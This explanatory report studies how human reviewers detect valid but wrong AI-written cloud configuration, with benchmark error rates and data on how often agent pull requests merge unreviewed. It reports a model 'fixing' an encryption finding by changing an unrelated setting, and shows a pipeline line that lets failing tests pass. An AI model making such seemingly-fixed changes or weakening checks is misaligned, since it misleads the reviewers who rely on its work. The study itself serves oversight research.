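# How well human reviewers detect plausible but wrong AI-written configuration

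## Configuration that is valid but wrong, and how its detection is measured

Configuration files control how computer systems run. They specify which servers and disks exist, which machines can reach them over the network, who holds which permissions, and how new versions of a program are deployed. Many organisations rent their servers from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keep the settings as versioned text, a practice called infrastructure as code. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as managing an organisation's IT through machine-readable files instead of setting up hardware by hand or using interactive tools. AI systems now write many of these files. Some are valid and look sensible but do the wrong thing, and a human reviewer often has to catch the error.

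Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, describes a small case. The file is a launch configuration, the template from which AWS starts new virtual machines, and its format is that of Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp that turns such text into real cloud resources. Checkov, a program that scans configuration for security faults, reported that the machines' disks were unencrypted. Without the two lines that set the machine's image and size, the file looked like this:

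```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
}
```

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, returned this repair:

```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  associate_public_ip_address = false
}
```

New machines would now start without a public internet address. That can be a reasonable security measure, but the disks are still unencrypted. The correct repair adds a setting for the machine's main disk and leaves the address alone:

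```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
  root_block_device {
    encrypted = true
  }
}
```

AWS's page *Unencrypted EBS Volumes* (EBS volumes are AWS's virtual disks) shows faulty and corrected code for the same problem, and its correction is exactly this change. The model did not lack information, because the first prompt in the procedure that led to the correct repair on a second attempt already contained the rule's identifier and description, the name of the affected resource and its line numbers.

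The wrong repair leaves the original fault in place while a reviewer who approves it believes it is fixed, and it cuts off anyone who relied on reaching those machines directly. A fault of this kind, where a valid file does something other than what the engineer asked for, is an intent error. This one is easy to see because Chauhan took the file from Checkov's test suite, where the maintainers keep minimal examples. Real files are longer. The 153 working AWS templates that Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected from public sources for *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* average 155 lines and seven resources.

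### Levels of correctness

A configuration file can be right at one level and wrong at another, and different tools test the different levels.

| Level | What tests it | The wrong disk repair |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | `terraform validate` | Passes |
| It fits the schema | `terraform validate` | Passes: the attribute exists and accepts `false` |
| It yields a plan | `terraform plan` | Should pass, with the address change listed |
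| It passes policy rules | A policy scanner such as Checkov | Fails the disk-encryption rule |
| It does what the engineer asked | A person, or a check built from a statement of intent | Fails |

Validation consists of parsing and schema checks. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes a test of syntax and internal consistency, including attribute names and value types, that doesn't contact the cloud provider. Such tests catch real mistakes, several of which *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) found in AI-written files: references to undeclared resources, pairs of resources that depend on each other, and code for the wrong version of a provider's interface. These faults concern how the parts of a file fit together, not what the file is for.

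To create a plan, Terraform reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the file, and lists the actions that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Nothing changes until someone applies the plan. A file can still pass the early checks and fail on deployment. Zhang and colleagues describe a template that names an outdated machine image, which passes static checks but fails when the provider tries to create the machine.

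Previews can also miss errors. *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi, 2024) gives an example in Pulumi, a tool for writing infrastructure as code in an ordinary programming language. The example program deploys a website that shows a random word from a list of three. It draws a number from zero to three, but the list's positions run from zero to two, so drawing a three crashes the program. A preview misses this error because the number isn't generated until deployment, and the preview skips the code that depends on it.

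Policy scanners check configuration against fixed rules. Checkov has more than 750 predefined rules, and users can add their own. A repair passes Chauhan's scanner-based test if the file still parses, the original finding is gone, and no new finding appears. In the Terraform trials, every repair parsed, but only 32 to 50 percent of single-attempt repairs met all three conditions. The wrong disk repair failed because the scanner happened to have a rule for unencrypted disks.

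Suppose instead that the model had added the encryption but also removed the public address. The file would parse, the finding would disappear, and removing the address would trigger no new finding. But if customers connect to those machines over the internet, the service would be down. A rule can also flag a file that does what its author wants. The random-word website has to be open to the public, so a rule against public storage would flag it. Passing the policy rules is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing what the engineer asked.

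Testing that last level requires a written record of what the engineer asked for. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the intent a model could infer unaided. They gave it the source code of three applications, without the developers' own deployment files, and had it write the configuration to run them. All three ran, one of them after a version update. The model reconstructed the services, ports and dependencies correctly, but consistently left out network separation and limits on access to internal ports. Three applications are a small sample, but the reason for the omission is general. Source code shows which port a service listens on, but often contains nothing about whether outsiders should be able to reach it. Grynets and colleagues define the minimum specification as everything the deployment requires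 except what a model can reliably infer.

Zhang and colleagues had a cloud engineer write down the missing intent for 51 of their tasks. The engineer used Checkov's format for custom rules to list the resources that a correct file must create and the attributes those resources must have. A program can then test intent as it tests any other policy. This takes an expert's time on every task, and the program won't test a requirement that the expert forgot to list.

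### What a reviewer has to work with

If nobody has written such a list, whoever reviews the change has to compare it with what was intended. Review usually happens in a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository of files. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author edits a separate copy, opens the request, answers comments on particular lines, and merges the change once the reviews and required checks are complete. Reviewers see the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, along with the results of automated checks. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a status display that lists anything still blocking the merge, such as a missing approval.

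Teams that use Terraform can also show the reviewer the plan. HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again just before applying it, because someone may have changed the live system in the meantime. It leaves the reader to judge whether the plan matches the intent.

For the wrong disk repair, the reviewer would see one line change from `true` to `false` and a green mark beside validation. The fault is a missing block, so the diff contains no faulty line. To catch it, the reviewer has to know what disk encryption looks like in this provider's format and notice that it is missing.

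Most measurements of human detection come from program code, where reviewers have more help than they do with configuration, especially from tests. Sokolowski and colleagues examined all 12,945 public Pulumi projects on GitHub in August 2022 and found unit tests, which check that small parts of a program produce the expected results, in 118 of them, or about 1 percent. Earlier studies that they cite found testing in more than half of public software projects. The 1 percent figure is four years old, and Pulumi is the extreme case. Across all tools that express infrastructure in general programming languages, 25 percent of projects had tests.

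The effort and expense of testing explain much of the gap. A useful unit test needs a stand-in for every cloud resource that accepts and rejects the same settings as the real provider, and writing these stand-ins can take more code than the program under test. The alternative is to deploy to the real cloud, which can take hours and cost money.

Chauhan points out that attributes differ across hundreds of resource types, so repairing configuration correctly also depends on knowledge of one provider's product, which fixing a Python function usually does not require. Errors have wider consequences too, because a bug in infrastructure code affects the whole system, as Sokolowski and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues add that Terraform has no built-in way to roll back, so a failed deployment can leave half-created resources that someone has to clean up by hand. This suggests that detection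 rates from program code are more likely to overstate than understate how well reviewers detect errors in configuration, though only a direct measurement could settle it.

### Measuring detection

Experimenters usually plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the material and count how many the reviewers flag. For example, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured how often people overseeing a coding agent (an AI system that writes and submits changes) noticed the agent's silent defects.

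The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong changes that a reviewer or an automated check flags. The false acceptance rate, 1 − h, is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer judges correct. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct changes that the reviewer flags as wrong. Automated checks also raise false alarms. On two of Chauhan's files, Checkov kept reporting the original fault because of other resources in the same file, regardless of the repair. The base rate, p, is the share of changes that are wrong before review. In medical statistics, h is called sensitivity, 1 − f specificity and p prevalence.

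A team that merges whatever its reviewers approve needs one more number, the share of approved changes that are wrong:

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This rate is the number of wrong changes the reviewer lets through, divided by the total number of changes let through, wrong or correct. In medical terms, it is one minus the negative predictive value, which *Medical Diagnostic Tests* defines as true negatives divided by all negative results.

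Suppose 5 percent of changes are wrong (p), and a reviewer flags 60 percent of the wrong changes (h) and 10 percent of the correct ones (f). These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Of 1,000 changes, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer flags 30 of them and approves 20. Of the 950 correct changes, the reviewer flags 95 and approves 855. So 20 of the 875 approved changes are wrong, or about 2.3 percent. Of the 125 flagged changes, 95 are correct, so roughly three flags in four are false alarms, even though the false alarm rate is only 10 percent.

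Changing one input at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Share wrong, p | Detection rate, h | False alarm rate, f | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 5.0% |

The last row shows why a detection rate alone can't establish that review helped. A reviewer who rejects 60 percent of all changes at random will have a 60 percent detection rate, but the approved changes will contain the same share of errors as the unreviewed ones. Review reduces that share only to the extent that h exceeds f. Once it does, the false alarm rate has little further effect on the share of wrong approvals and mainly adds work for the people who must look into each flag.

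The formula covers only one round of review. A flagged change normally comes back in a new version, which may be wrong in a new way. The disk repair, for example, was made in response to a flag.

The same reviewer can look safe or unsafe depending on the base rate of faulty files the AI system produces. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* illustrates this effect with a medical test that has 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. About 11 percent of the test's negative results, which correspond to files a reviewer approves, are wrong when half the people tested have the condition, compared with about 1 percent when 5 percent have it.

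This arithmetic treats h and f as fixed while p varies. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, that assumption is sound for practical purposes with medical tests, but it holds less well for human attention. People who search images for a target miss it far more often when targets are rare, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect extends to trained radiologists and airport security staff. In one simulated baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the frequency of targets from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

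Looking for a weapon in an X-ray image differs from reading a diff, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, an experiment that plants errors in half its material may overstate what the same reviewers would catch at work. If h in the worked example fell from 60 to 40 percent, the share of wrong changes among those approved would rise from 2.3 to 3.4 percent.

Detection may also depend on who or what the reviewer believes wrote the change. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU AI Act, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of this bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard research definition, which covers both omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine missed it, and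 commission errors, where they follow a machine's wrong advice.

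## Errors left in AI-written configuration after it passes validation

If validation runs before review, the reviewer's base rate of errors is the share of valid files that are still wrong. Several benchmarks measure this share for AI-written configuration. They give a model a written request, check that the resulting file is valid, and then test it against a record of what the request called for.

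The first benchmark built for this purpose, IaC-Eval, appeared in 2024 and contains 458 requests for AWS infrastructure. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, quote a GPT-4 score of 19.36 percent. That score is now only of historical interest because the model is several generations old and the benchmark had faults. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran its reference answers, only 59 percent passed `terraform plan`. They also found 117 sets of intent rules that contained errors or allowed only one way of meeting the request.

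### An error taxonomy for AI-written Terraform

Nekrasov and colleagues corrected the benchmark and used it to classify the errors of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model wrote one Terraform file for each request. Each file first went through what they call technical validation, which is stricter than a syntax and schema check because the file must also yield a plan. Only the files that passed went on to intent validation, where a program called Open Policy Agent compared them with rules listing the resources and settings that the request required. When a file failed intent validation, one researcher read it against the request and labelled the mismatch, and two others reviewed the labels.

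Of the 458 files, 288 failed the technical stage. More than half of their error messages concerned arguments, blocks or resource types that, judging by the changelogs, had never existed in Terraform's AWS provider, the plug-in that connects Terraform to AWS. A reviewer need never see such errors, because Terraform rejects the file. Of the 170 files that passed, 124 met the intent rules and 46 did not, so 27 percent of the valid files were apparently wrong. The labels fall into four categories:

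| Intent error | Count |
|---|---|
| A resource that does not match the request | 14 |
| A necessary resource missing | 12 |
| An outdated resource | 10 |
| The right resources with wrong settings | 6 |

The counts add up to 42, four fewer than the number of files that failed. The request often implied the missing resources without naming them, so the model had to infer them from knowledge of AWS. The outdated resources may not all be errors, because providers keep an old resource type working for a while after they announce its removal, and a file that uses one may still deploy what the engineer asked for. The other three categories come to 32 of the 170 valid files, or 19 percent.

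The paper's examples show how hard it is to say what counts as an intent error. One request asked for a serverless cluster of MSK, AWS's managed Kafka messaging system, with three broker nodes. GPT-4o wrote configuration for an ordinary cluster, and Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that it defaulted to the more common resource type. But a serverless MSK cluster has no setting for the number of brokers, so no file could have met both requirements, and a person would have asked which one mattered.

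Their example of a wrong setting is even weaker. The model was asked for a web server environment in Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that hosts applications, and left out the line `tier = "WebServer"`. The AWS provider defaults to that value, so the environment would have been created as requested. Some of the 46 failures are therefore false alarms, though the rules may also have missed real errors.

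The taxonomy has no category for wrong links between resources or for overly broad permissions. One likely reason is that the tasks are small. Zhang and colleagues count an average of 42 lines and four resources per file in IaC-Eval, so there are few links to get wrong.

### More valid files, and more wrong ones among them

Nekrasov and colleagues then added extracts from the AWS provider's documentation to each GPT-4o request. The share of files that passed technical validation rose from 37 percent to as much as 84 percent, depending on how they selected the extracts. The share of valid files that met the intent rules stayed between 73 and 75 percent, so the number of valid files that failed those rules rose from 46 to 100. A team that adopted the method would get far more usable files, but its reviewers would also face about twice as many plausible wrong ones.

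The same thing can happen when a stronger model replaces a weaker one. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks to current versions of Terraform and the AWS provider. GPT-5.4 passed every stage on 62.4 percent of them at the first attempt, compared with 41.4 percent for GPT-4o. The intent failures look like this:

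| Model | Files that yield a plan | Of these, fail the intent rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 18 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 28 | 19% |

Jouini calls this failure promotion, meaning that a file that would once have failed early now reaches the last stage. The newer model is better overall, but its valid files were no more likely to be right than the older model's.

It is less clear how many of these failures are real errors. In a further test, GPT-4o could look up documentation and retry up to three times after an error, and 14 intent failures remained. Jouini then showed the model the text of the rules, and 11 of the 14 disappeared. Those rules had required particular labels that were not in the request, such as the name "example" for a storage bucket. The remaining three came from faults in the benchmark, such as rules that contradicted themselves. None of the 14 was a clear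 case of infrastructure that would have behaved wrongly.

Even if all 14 of these tasks were among GPT-5.4's 28 failures, 14 failures would remain, about 10 percent of its valid files. A reasonable estimate of that model's failure rate on small, clearly worded tasks is therefore 10 to 19 percent of valid files, provided the benchmark has no more faults of the same kind. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these intent tests, and stronger models have appeared since.

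Jouini's results also suggest that documentation might help with intent. When GPT-4o could look up documentation while it wrote, only 9 of its 140 valid files (6 percent) failed the intent rules. Nekrasov and colleagues saw no such gain, possibly because they chose the extracts before the model began, though the two studies also differ in their tasks and rules.

### Longer templates and changes to existing code

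Results are worse on larger tasks. Zhang and colleagues had six models write templates for CloudFormation, AWS's configuration format. After each failed attempt, they returned the error messages to the model, and an engineer added hints where the messages were not enough. Within 25 rounds, every model could produce a deployable template for more than 90 percent of the tasks.

Successful deployment was a poor guide to whether a template did what the user intended. For the 51 tasks with an expert's list of requirements, Zhang and colleagues scored the last template that each model produced. A template passed the resource test if it created all the listed resources, and the attribute test if the listed settings had the right values. On average, 58.8 percent of templates passed the resource test, 40.5 percent passed the attribute test and 25.2 percent passed both, so fewer than half of the templates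 with all the right resources also had the right settings. Claude 3.7 did best, passing both tests on 16 of the 51 tasks (31.4 percent).

All six models date from early 2025 or before, so 25 percent is not a reliable guide to the current rate. The results probably differ from those on the smaller tasks because the templates were longer and the list was stricter. Some mismatches may also involve settings that the request didn't specify, as with Jouini's bucket labels.

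Most work on infrastructure changes something that already exists. Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-InfraBench*, a set of 100 such tasks in the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which turns engineers' Python descriptions of infrastructure into CloudFormation templates. For each task, they cut a block of code out of a working project, described in words what it should do, and asked the model to write it. They gave the model the rest of the project, about ten files on average. Unit tests then checked the generated template for the right resources, permissions and connections.

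Of the 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 34 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 64 percent after a second attempt, for which it was given the error messages and test results. The highest score was 65 percent, for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that also received documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that these second-attempt scores may be too optimistic, since the test messages sometimes contain the expected value. An engineer with a new request has no such tests. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its models are from 2025 or earlier.

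Across models, syntax errors and misused properties made up 40 to 85 percent of failures, and tools would catch many of those. Logical errors, where the code was sound but did not do what the task required, made up 5 to 30 percent. The 66 percent of answers that the best model got wrong therefore can't all be assumed to be plausible but wrong.

Grynets and colleagues point out that all of these benchmarks begin with a carefully written request. In ordinary work, part of the job is to find out what the system needs. A model that works from one line in a ticket has to guess more, so the same model could make intent errors more often in practice than on benchmarks.

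### Valid files that are insecure

Requests often leave security requirements unsaid. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, from August 2026, measured whether models that write valid Terraform also write secure Terraform, using seven models and 17 scenarios involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each model wrote 510 files under prompts that gave no security instructions, general ones, or a detailed list of rules to satisfy. Two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, then tested the valid files. Checkov failed a file if it broke any of the scanner's AWS rules, whereas Trivy failed it only for findings of medium severity or above.

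The table below shows the results for the three commercial models and the best open model. The scanner columns cover valid files that the models wrote when the prompt included the detailed list.

| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
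| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

Passing validation did not indicate that a file was secure. WizardCoder produced valid files almost as often as Gemini, but none of its valid files passed Checkov's security checks. Under the same prompts, the other three open models had only one Checkov pass in total.

The commercial models' results depended heavily on the prompt. Without security instructions, none of the three models' files in the comparison passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy. The models could evidently write many of the protections but seldom added them unasked. Oddly, GPT-5.4 passed Trivy less often with the detailed list than with general instructions. The explanation offered is that the list led it to write more elaborate encryption and logging, with dependencies that Trivy could not resolve, so the scanner may account for part of the drop.

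The Checkov column mostly measures hardening. The rules that failed most often checked for event notifications on storage buckets (583 failures), copies of buckets in a second region (534) and logs of network traffic (229). Unless the organisation requires these measures, a file without them does what the engineer asked.

One broken rule is also enough to fail a whole file. Zhang and colleagues found that templates passed 75.3 percent of Checkov's individual checks on average, but only 8.4 percent of the templates with applicable rules passed all of them. Trivy's threshold is closer to what a reviewer would call a fault. By that standard, Claude Opus 4's results ranged from a handful of passes to 92.5 percent, depending largely on whether the prompt asked for secure templates.

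### Comparison with errors in human-written infrastructure code

People make mistakes in infrastructure code too, and reviewers have learned what to look for from those mistakes. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, read the history of 285 open-source projects and classified 3,364 changes that fixed a defect. They arrived at eight categories, the same ones that an earlier study had found for a different tool:

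| Defect | Changes |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 933 |
| Configuration data (wrong settings or values) | 895 |
| Dependencies | 613 |
| Cloud services | 407 |
| Documentation | 407 |
| Security | 158 |
| Conditional logic | 50 |
| Different results when run again | 7 |

Oliveira and colleagues then ran an automatic classifier over 541 projects, including 94 from two Brazilian companies. Defects in configuration data were the most common kind, appearing in 10 to 12 percent of all changes to infrastructure code. Just under two thirds of these defects involved network settings, and most of the rest involved credentials. In one typical fix, an engineer changed a service's port from 8332 to 9650.

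At first sight, people and AI models make different errors in configuration. People's errors are usually wrong values in resources that belong in the file. In GPT-4o's valid files, 26 of the 42 intent errors were missing or mismatched resources, and only six were wrong settings. If this difference is real, a reviewer who has spent years checking ports and credentials will be checking the lines that are there, when the fault is often a missing line, as in the disk repair.

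The comparison is loose, however, because the human figures come from long-maintained projects where most of the resources already exist, while GPT-4o wrote new files from scratch. Zhang and colleagues' models did worse on settings than on resources. A project's history also contains only the defects that somebody noticed. People fix a wrong port within days because it breaks a connection, but they may overlook an overly broad permission for years because it causes no failure. Security defects appeared in only 0.4 to 0.6 percent of changes in the larger sample, which may reflect how seldom people notice them more than how seldom people make them.

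### What a reviewer needs to know to see each kind

The kinds of error differ in where a reviewer would find the evidence. The grouping below is an inference from the examples, since none of these studies showed the files to reviewers.

| Kind of error | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link between resources | A database network connected to public routes | Often in the file |
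| Outdated resource | A type that the provider has announced it will remove | The provider's documentation |
| Missing resource | A backup schedule that the engineer asked for and the file lacks | The request |
| Mismatched resource | An ordinary cluster in place of a serverless one | The request |
| Permission too broad | Access in every region where one was enough | The request |
| Wrong value | Port 8332 for a service that listens on 9650 | The running system |

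A wrong link is the easiest for an outsider to catch, if the author chose good names. In this made-up case, the file connects a private database subnet (a section of a network) to the routes that lead to the internet:

```
resource "aws_route_table_association" "db" {
  subnet_id      = aws_subnet.database.id
  route_table_id = aws_route_table.public.id
}
```

Terraform accepts a configuration that associates the `database` subnet with the `public` route table, because both values are identifiers of the right kind. A careful reader will wonder why `database` and `public` appear together. If the two route tables were named `main` and `secondary`, the reader would have to find and compare both definitions to notice the error.

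Recognizing a wrong value can require knowledge that is in neither the file nor the request. Oliveira and colleagues cite a report of a group of servers that AWS kept restarting although every component was set up correctly. The configuration allowed too little time before the first health check, so AWS marked machines as unhealthy while they were still starting. Whether 60 seconds is enough depends on how long the application takes to start, which only somebody who has run it will know.

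Permissions depend most directly on the request. One of Tarasova and colleagues' tasks asks for a program to have full use of Transcribe, AWS's speech-to-text service, on all resources. It also asks for permission to run AI models and agents in Bedrock, another AWS service, but only in the Oregon region. A wrong answer could look like this in Terraform (the example is invented, not taken from a model's output):

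```
statement {
  actions   = ["transcribe:*"]
  resources = ["*"]
}
statement {
  actions   = ["bedrock:Invoke*"]
  resources = ["*"]
}
```

The two statements look equally permissive. The first is what the engineer asked for. The second gives access in every region, when it should have been limited to AWS's Oregon region, `us-west-2`, by naming `arn:aws:bedrock:us-west-2:*:*`. The program will work either way, so checking that it runs won't reveal the error. A reviewer who flags every asterisk will wrongly flag the first statement too. Reviewers can't tell which statement is wrong unless they have read the request.

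## Whether anyone reviews AI-written infrastructure changes

If people review a share r of all changes and flag a share h of the wrong ones they see, they catch r × h of all wrong changes, assuming wrong changes are as likely to be reviewed as correct ones. At the 60 percent detection rate from the earlier worked example, people who review half of all changes catch 30 percent of the wrong ones. The 
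share reviewed is much easier to measure than the detection rate, because GitHub records who commented on each public pull request and who approved it.

### Agent changes that merge without outside review

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) analysed 26,999 merged pull requests from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M collections, all from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks). AIDev supplied 21,855 pull requests by coding agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the pull requests date from June and July 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since then.

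The study covers mixed pull requests, which change both application code and infrastructure files, for example by adding a feature and the pipeline that deploys it. About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests were mixed. Pull requests that changed only infrastructure files were about as common, but Soualhi and Suleiman left them out of the comparison, so the results don't cover a pull request that edits only a Terraform file.

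Mixed pull requests tend to be larger than others, and size alone could affect review. To control for size, Soualhi and Suleiman paired mixed pull requests with ones that changed only application code. The two in each pair had to come from the same agent, change the same part of a project (such as a library or user interface), use the same family of programming languages, and either both change tests or both leave them alone. Among the candidates that met these conditions, they chose the one with the closest number of application files and used it only once. They dropped about a third of the mixed pull requests because no candidate was close enough in size. This left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. They matched pull requests by people separately, which produced 79 pairs.

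The matching therefore isolates the effect of infrastructure files within one kind of author. It doesn't pair agents with people.

| Author and collection | Files changed | Formal review | No outside comment or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 72.2% | 21.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | Mixed | 73.4% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Application only | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | Mixed | 36.2% | 56.2% |
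| Agents, AIDev | Application only | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | Mixed | 53.1% | 43.1% |

The last column counts pull requests that merged without a comment or review from any person other than the author. The few in neither column received comments but no formal review. Between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of the agents' mixed changes merged with no recorded comment or review from another person, compared with 19 percent of people's. Half of these unreviewed merges happened within 26 minutes in AIDev and within 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. When another person commented or reviewed, the median time to merge was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

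The two collections give conflicting results on whether infrastructure files attract more review. In AIDev, agents' changes were somewhat more likely to be reviewed if they included infrastructure. In MOSAIC-3M they were less likely, but that comparison has only 80 pairs. The gap in unreviewed merges was 11 pull requests, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). AIDev is the larger sample, but it lacks file lists for 94.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests, so it provides little evidence about that agent. For people's changes, infrastructure files made no detectable difference. These results suggest that project maintainers do not reliably look harder at a change because it touches infrastructure.

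The figures measure whether a second person visibly took part, so someone may still have read a change that was merged without outside review. The developer who prompted the agent may have checked every line before opening the pull request, or a maintainer may have read the diff and merged it without comment. GitHub's record would show neither. An approval, however, counts as a formal review even if the approver barely glanced at the change.

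They also describe pipelines more than cloud resources. More than 70 percent of the mixed agent changes in each collection touched pipeline files, while only 7 to 10 percent touched files such as Terraform's. Pipeline files pose a particular problem when nobody reviews them, because they control the automated checks. In this invented step for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines, the last line lets the job pass even if the tests fail:

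```
- name: Run tests
  run: npm test
  continue-on-error: true
```

A pull request that adds this line can get a green mark because of the line itself. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification. They recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for infrastructure directories and require someone other than the author to approve changes there. This would raise r, but it can't ensure that the approver reads the change carefully.

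### What an odds ratio of 0.363 means

Maintainers often merge their own work without waiting for review, so agent-written changes could have a low review rate because maintainers use agents more. To rule this out, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M by outside contributors, who cannot merge their own changes. Of these, 82.7 percent of human-written changes and 63.6 percent of agent-written ones received a review. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, agent-written changes had 63.7 percent lower odds of human review (odds ratio 0.363, 95 percent confidence interval 0.293 to 0.451).

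That is not a 63.7 percent lower review rate. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To apply the ratio to a review rate of 72 percent, convert the rate to odds, multiply, and convert back:

0.72 / 0.28 = 2.57

2.57 × 0.363 = 0.93

0.93 / (1 + 0.93) = 0.48

The review rate falls by a third, from 72 to about 48 percent. The size of the drop depends on the starting rate, so 95 percent would fall to 87, and 50 percent to 27. Starting from the 82.7 percent that Soualhi and Suleiman observed for people, the calculation gives 63.4 percent, which is almost exactly the unadjusted rate for agents, so the adjustments made very little difference.

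If reviewers detect 60 percent of the errors they see, a fall in the review rate from 72 to 48 percent would reduce the share of wrong changes that reviewers catch from 43 to 29 percent. This is only an illustration, because although 72 percent is close to the measured review rate for people's mixed changes, the odds ratio comes from outside contributors' pull requests of every kind, most of which touched no infrastructure. The measured review rates for agents' mixed changes, 36.2 and 53.1 percent, are on either side of 48 percent.

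### Whether the gap comes from the author or the project

The regression behind the odds ratio adjusted for a project's popularity but did not compare agent and human changes within the same project. If outside contributors use agents more in projects that review little anyway, the ratio will partly reflect that difference between projects.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, with data up to June 2026. Pull requests with a visible trace of AI authorship, such as an agent's name in the commit record, had lower review rates than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The data cover software changes in general, not infrastructure changes specifically.

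That comparison counts every pull request equally, so a few repositories that merge AI-written changes in bulk can dominate it. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated a rate for each repository and weighted it by the number of core contributors. The gap then disappeared, as the figures for June 2026 show:

| How the average is taken | No AI trace | AI trace |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
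| Repositories weighted by core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Both rows are correct. The first shows how many AI-written changes merge without review. The second is better evidence on whether people review a change less because an AI wrote it, and it suggests that in most of these projects they don't. This weakens the case for reading the odds ratio of 0.363 as an effect of agent authorship, but doesn't refute it, because Bodkin and colleagues studied different projects almost a year later and did not look at outside contributors separately.

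The volume of changes seems to matter more. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only 19.8 percent in June 2026. Newly active repositories account for part of the decline, since the typical rate was still about 40 percent in repositories active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues did not establish how much of this work AI had written. But an organisation that automates its infrastructure changes could easily have such accounts, and an average across all authors would then overstate how much review those changes get.

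Reviews can also become less thorough while the review rate stays steady. Among reviewed changes without AI traces, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026. On AI-written changes, they left 1.44 in June 2026. Cleaner code could also explain fewer comments, as could AI reviewers pointing out the obvious faults first. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by June 2026, so their colleagues had far more to read.

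### Merge rates of agent-written infrastructure changes

For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) gathered 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed files for Terraform, CloudFormation or three tools that configure individual machines. Agents opened or contributed to fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025, and 8,057 in May 2026, about 23 percent of that month's total.

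Barrak and colleagues call an agent disclosed if it opens the pull request from its own account or a label on the pull request names it. They call it undisclosed if a developer or ordinary bot opens the pull request and only the commits reveal the agent, for instance through a line that lists it as co-author. Undisclosed agents account for 72 percent of the agent pull requests, so a count based on account names would miss most of them. The study counts pull requests as human if the agent left no trace.

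| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merge rate | Difference from people, same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Automation bots, which mostly update version numbers, submitted the remaining 111,192. The last column also adjusts for size, tool and month.

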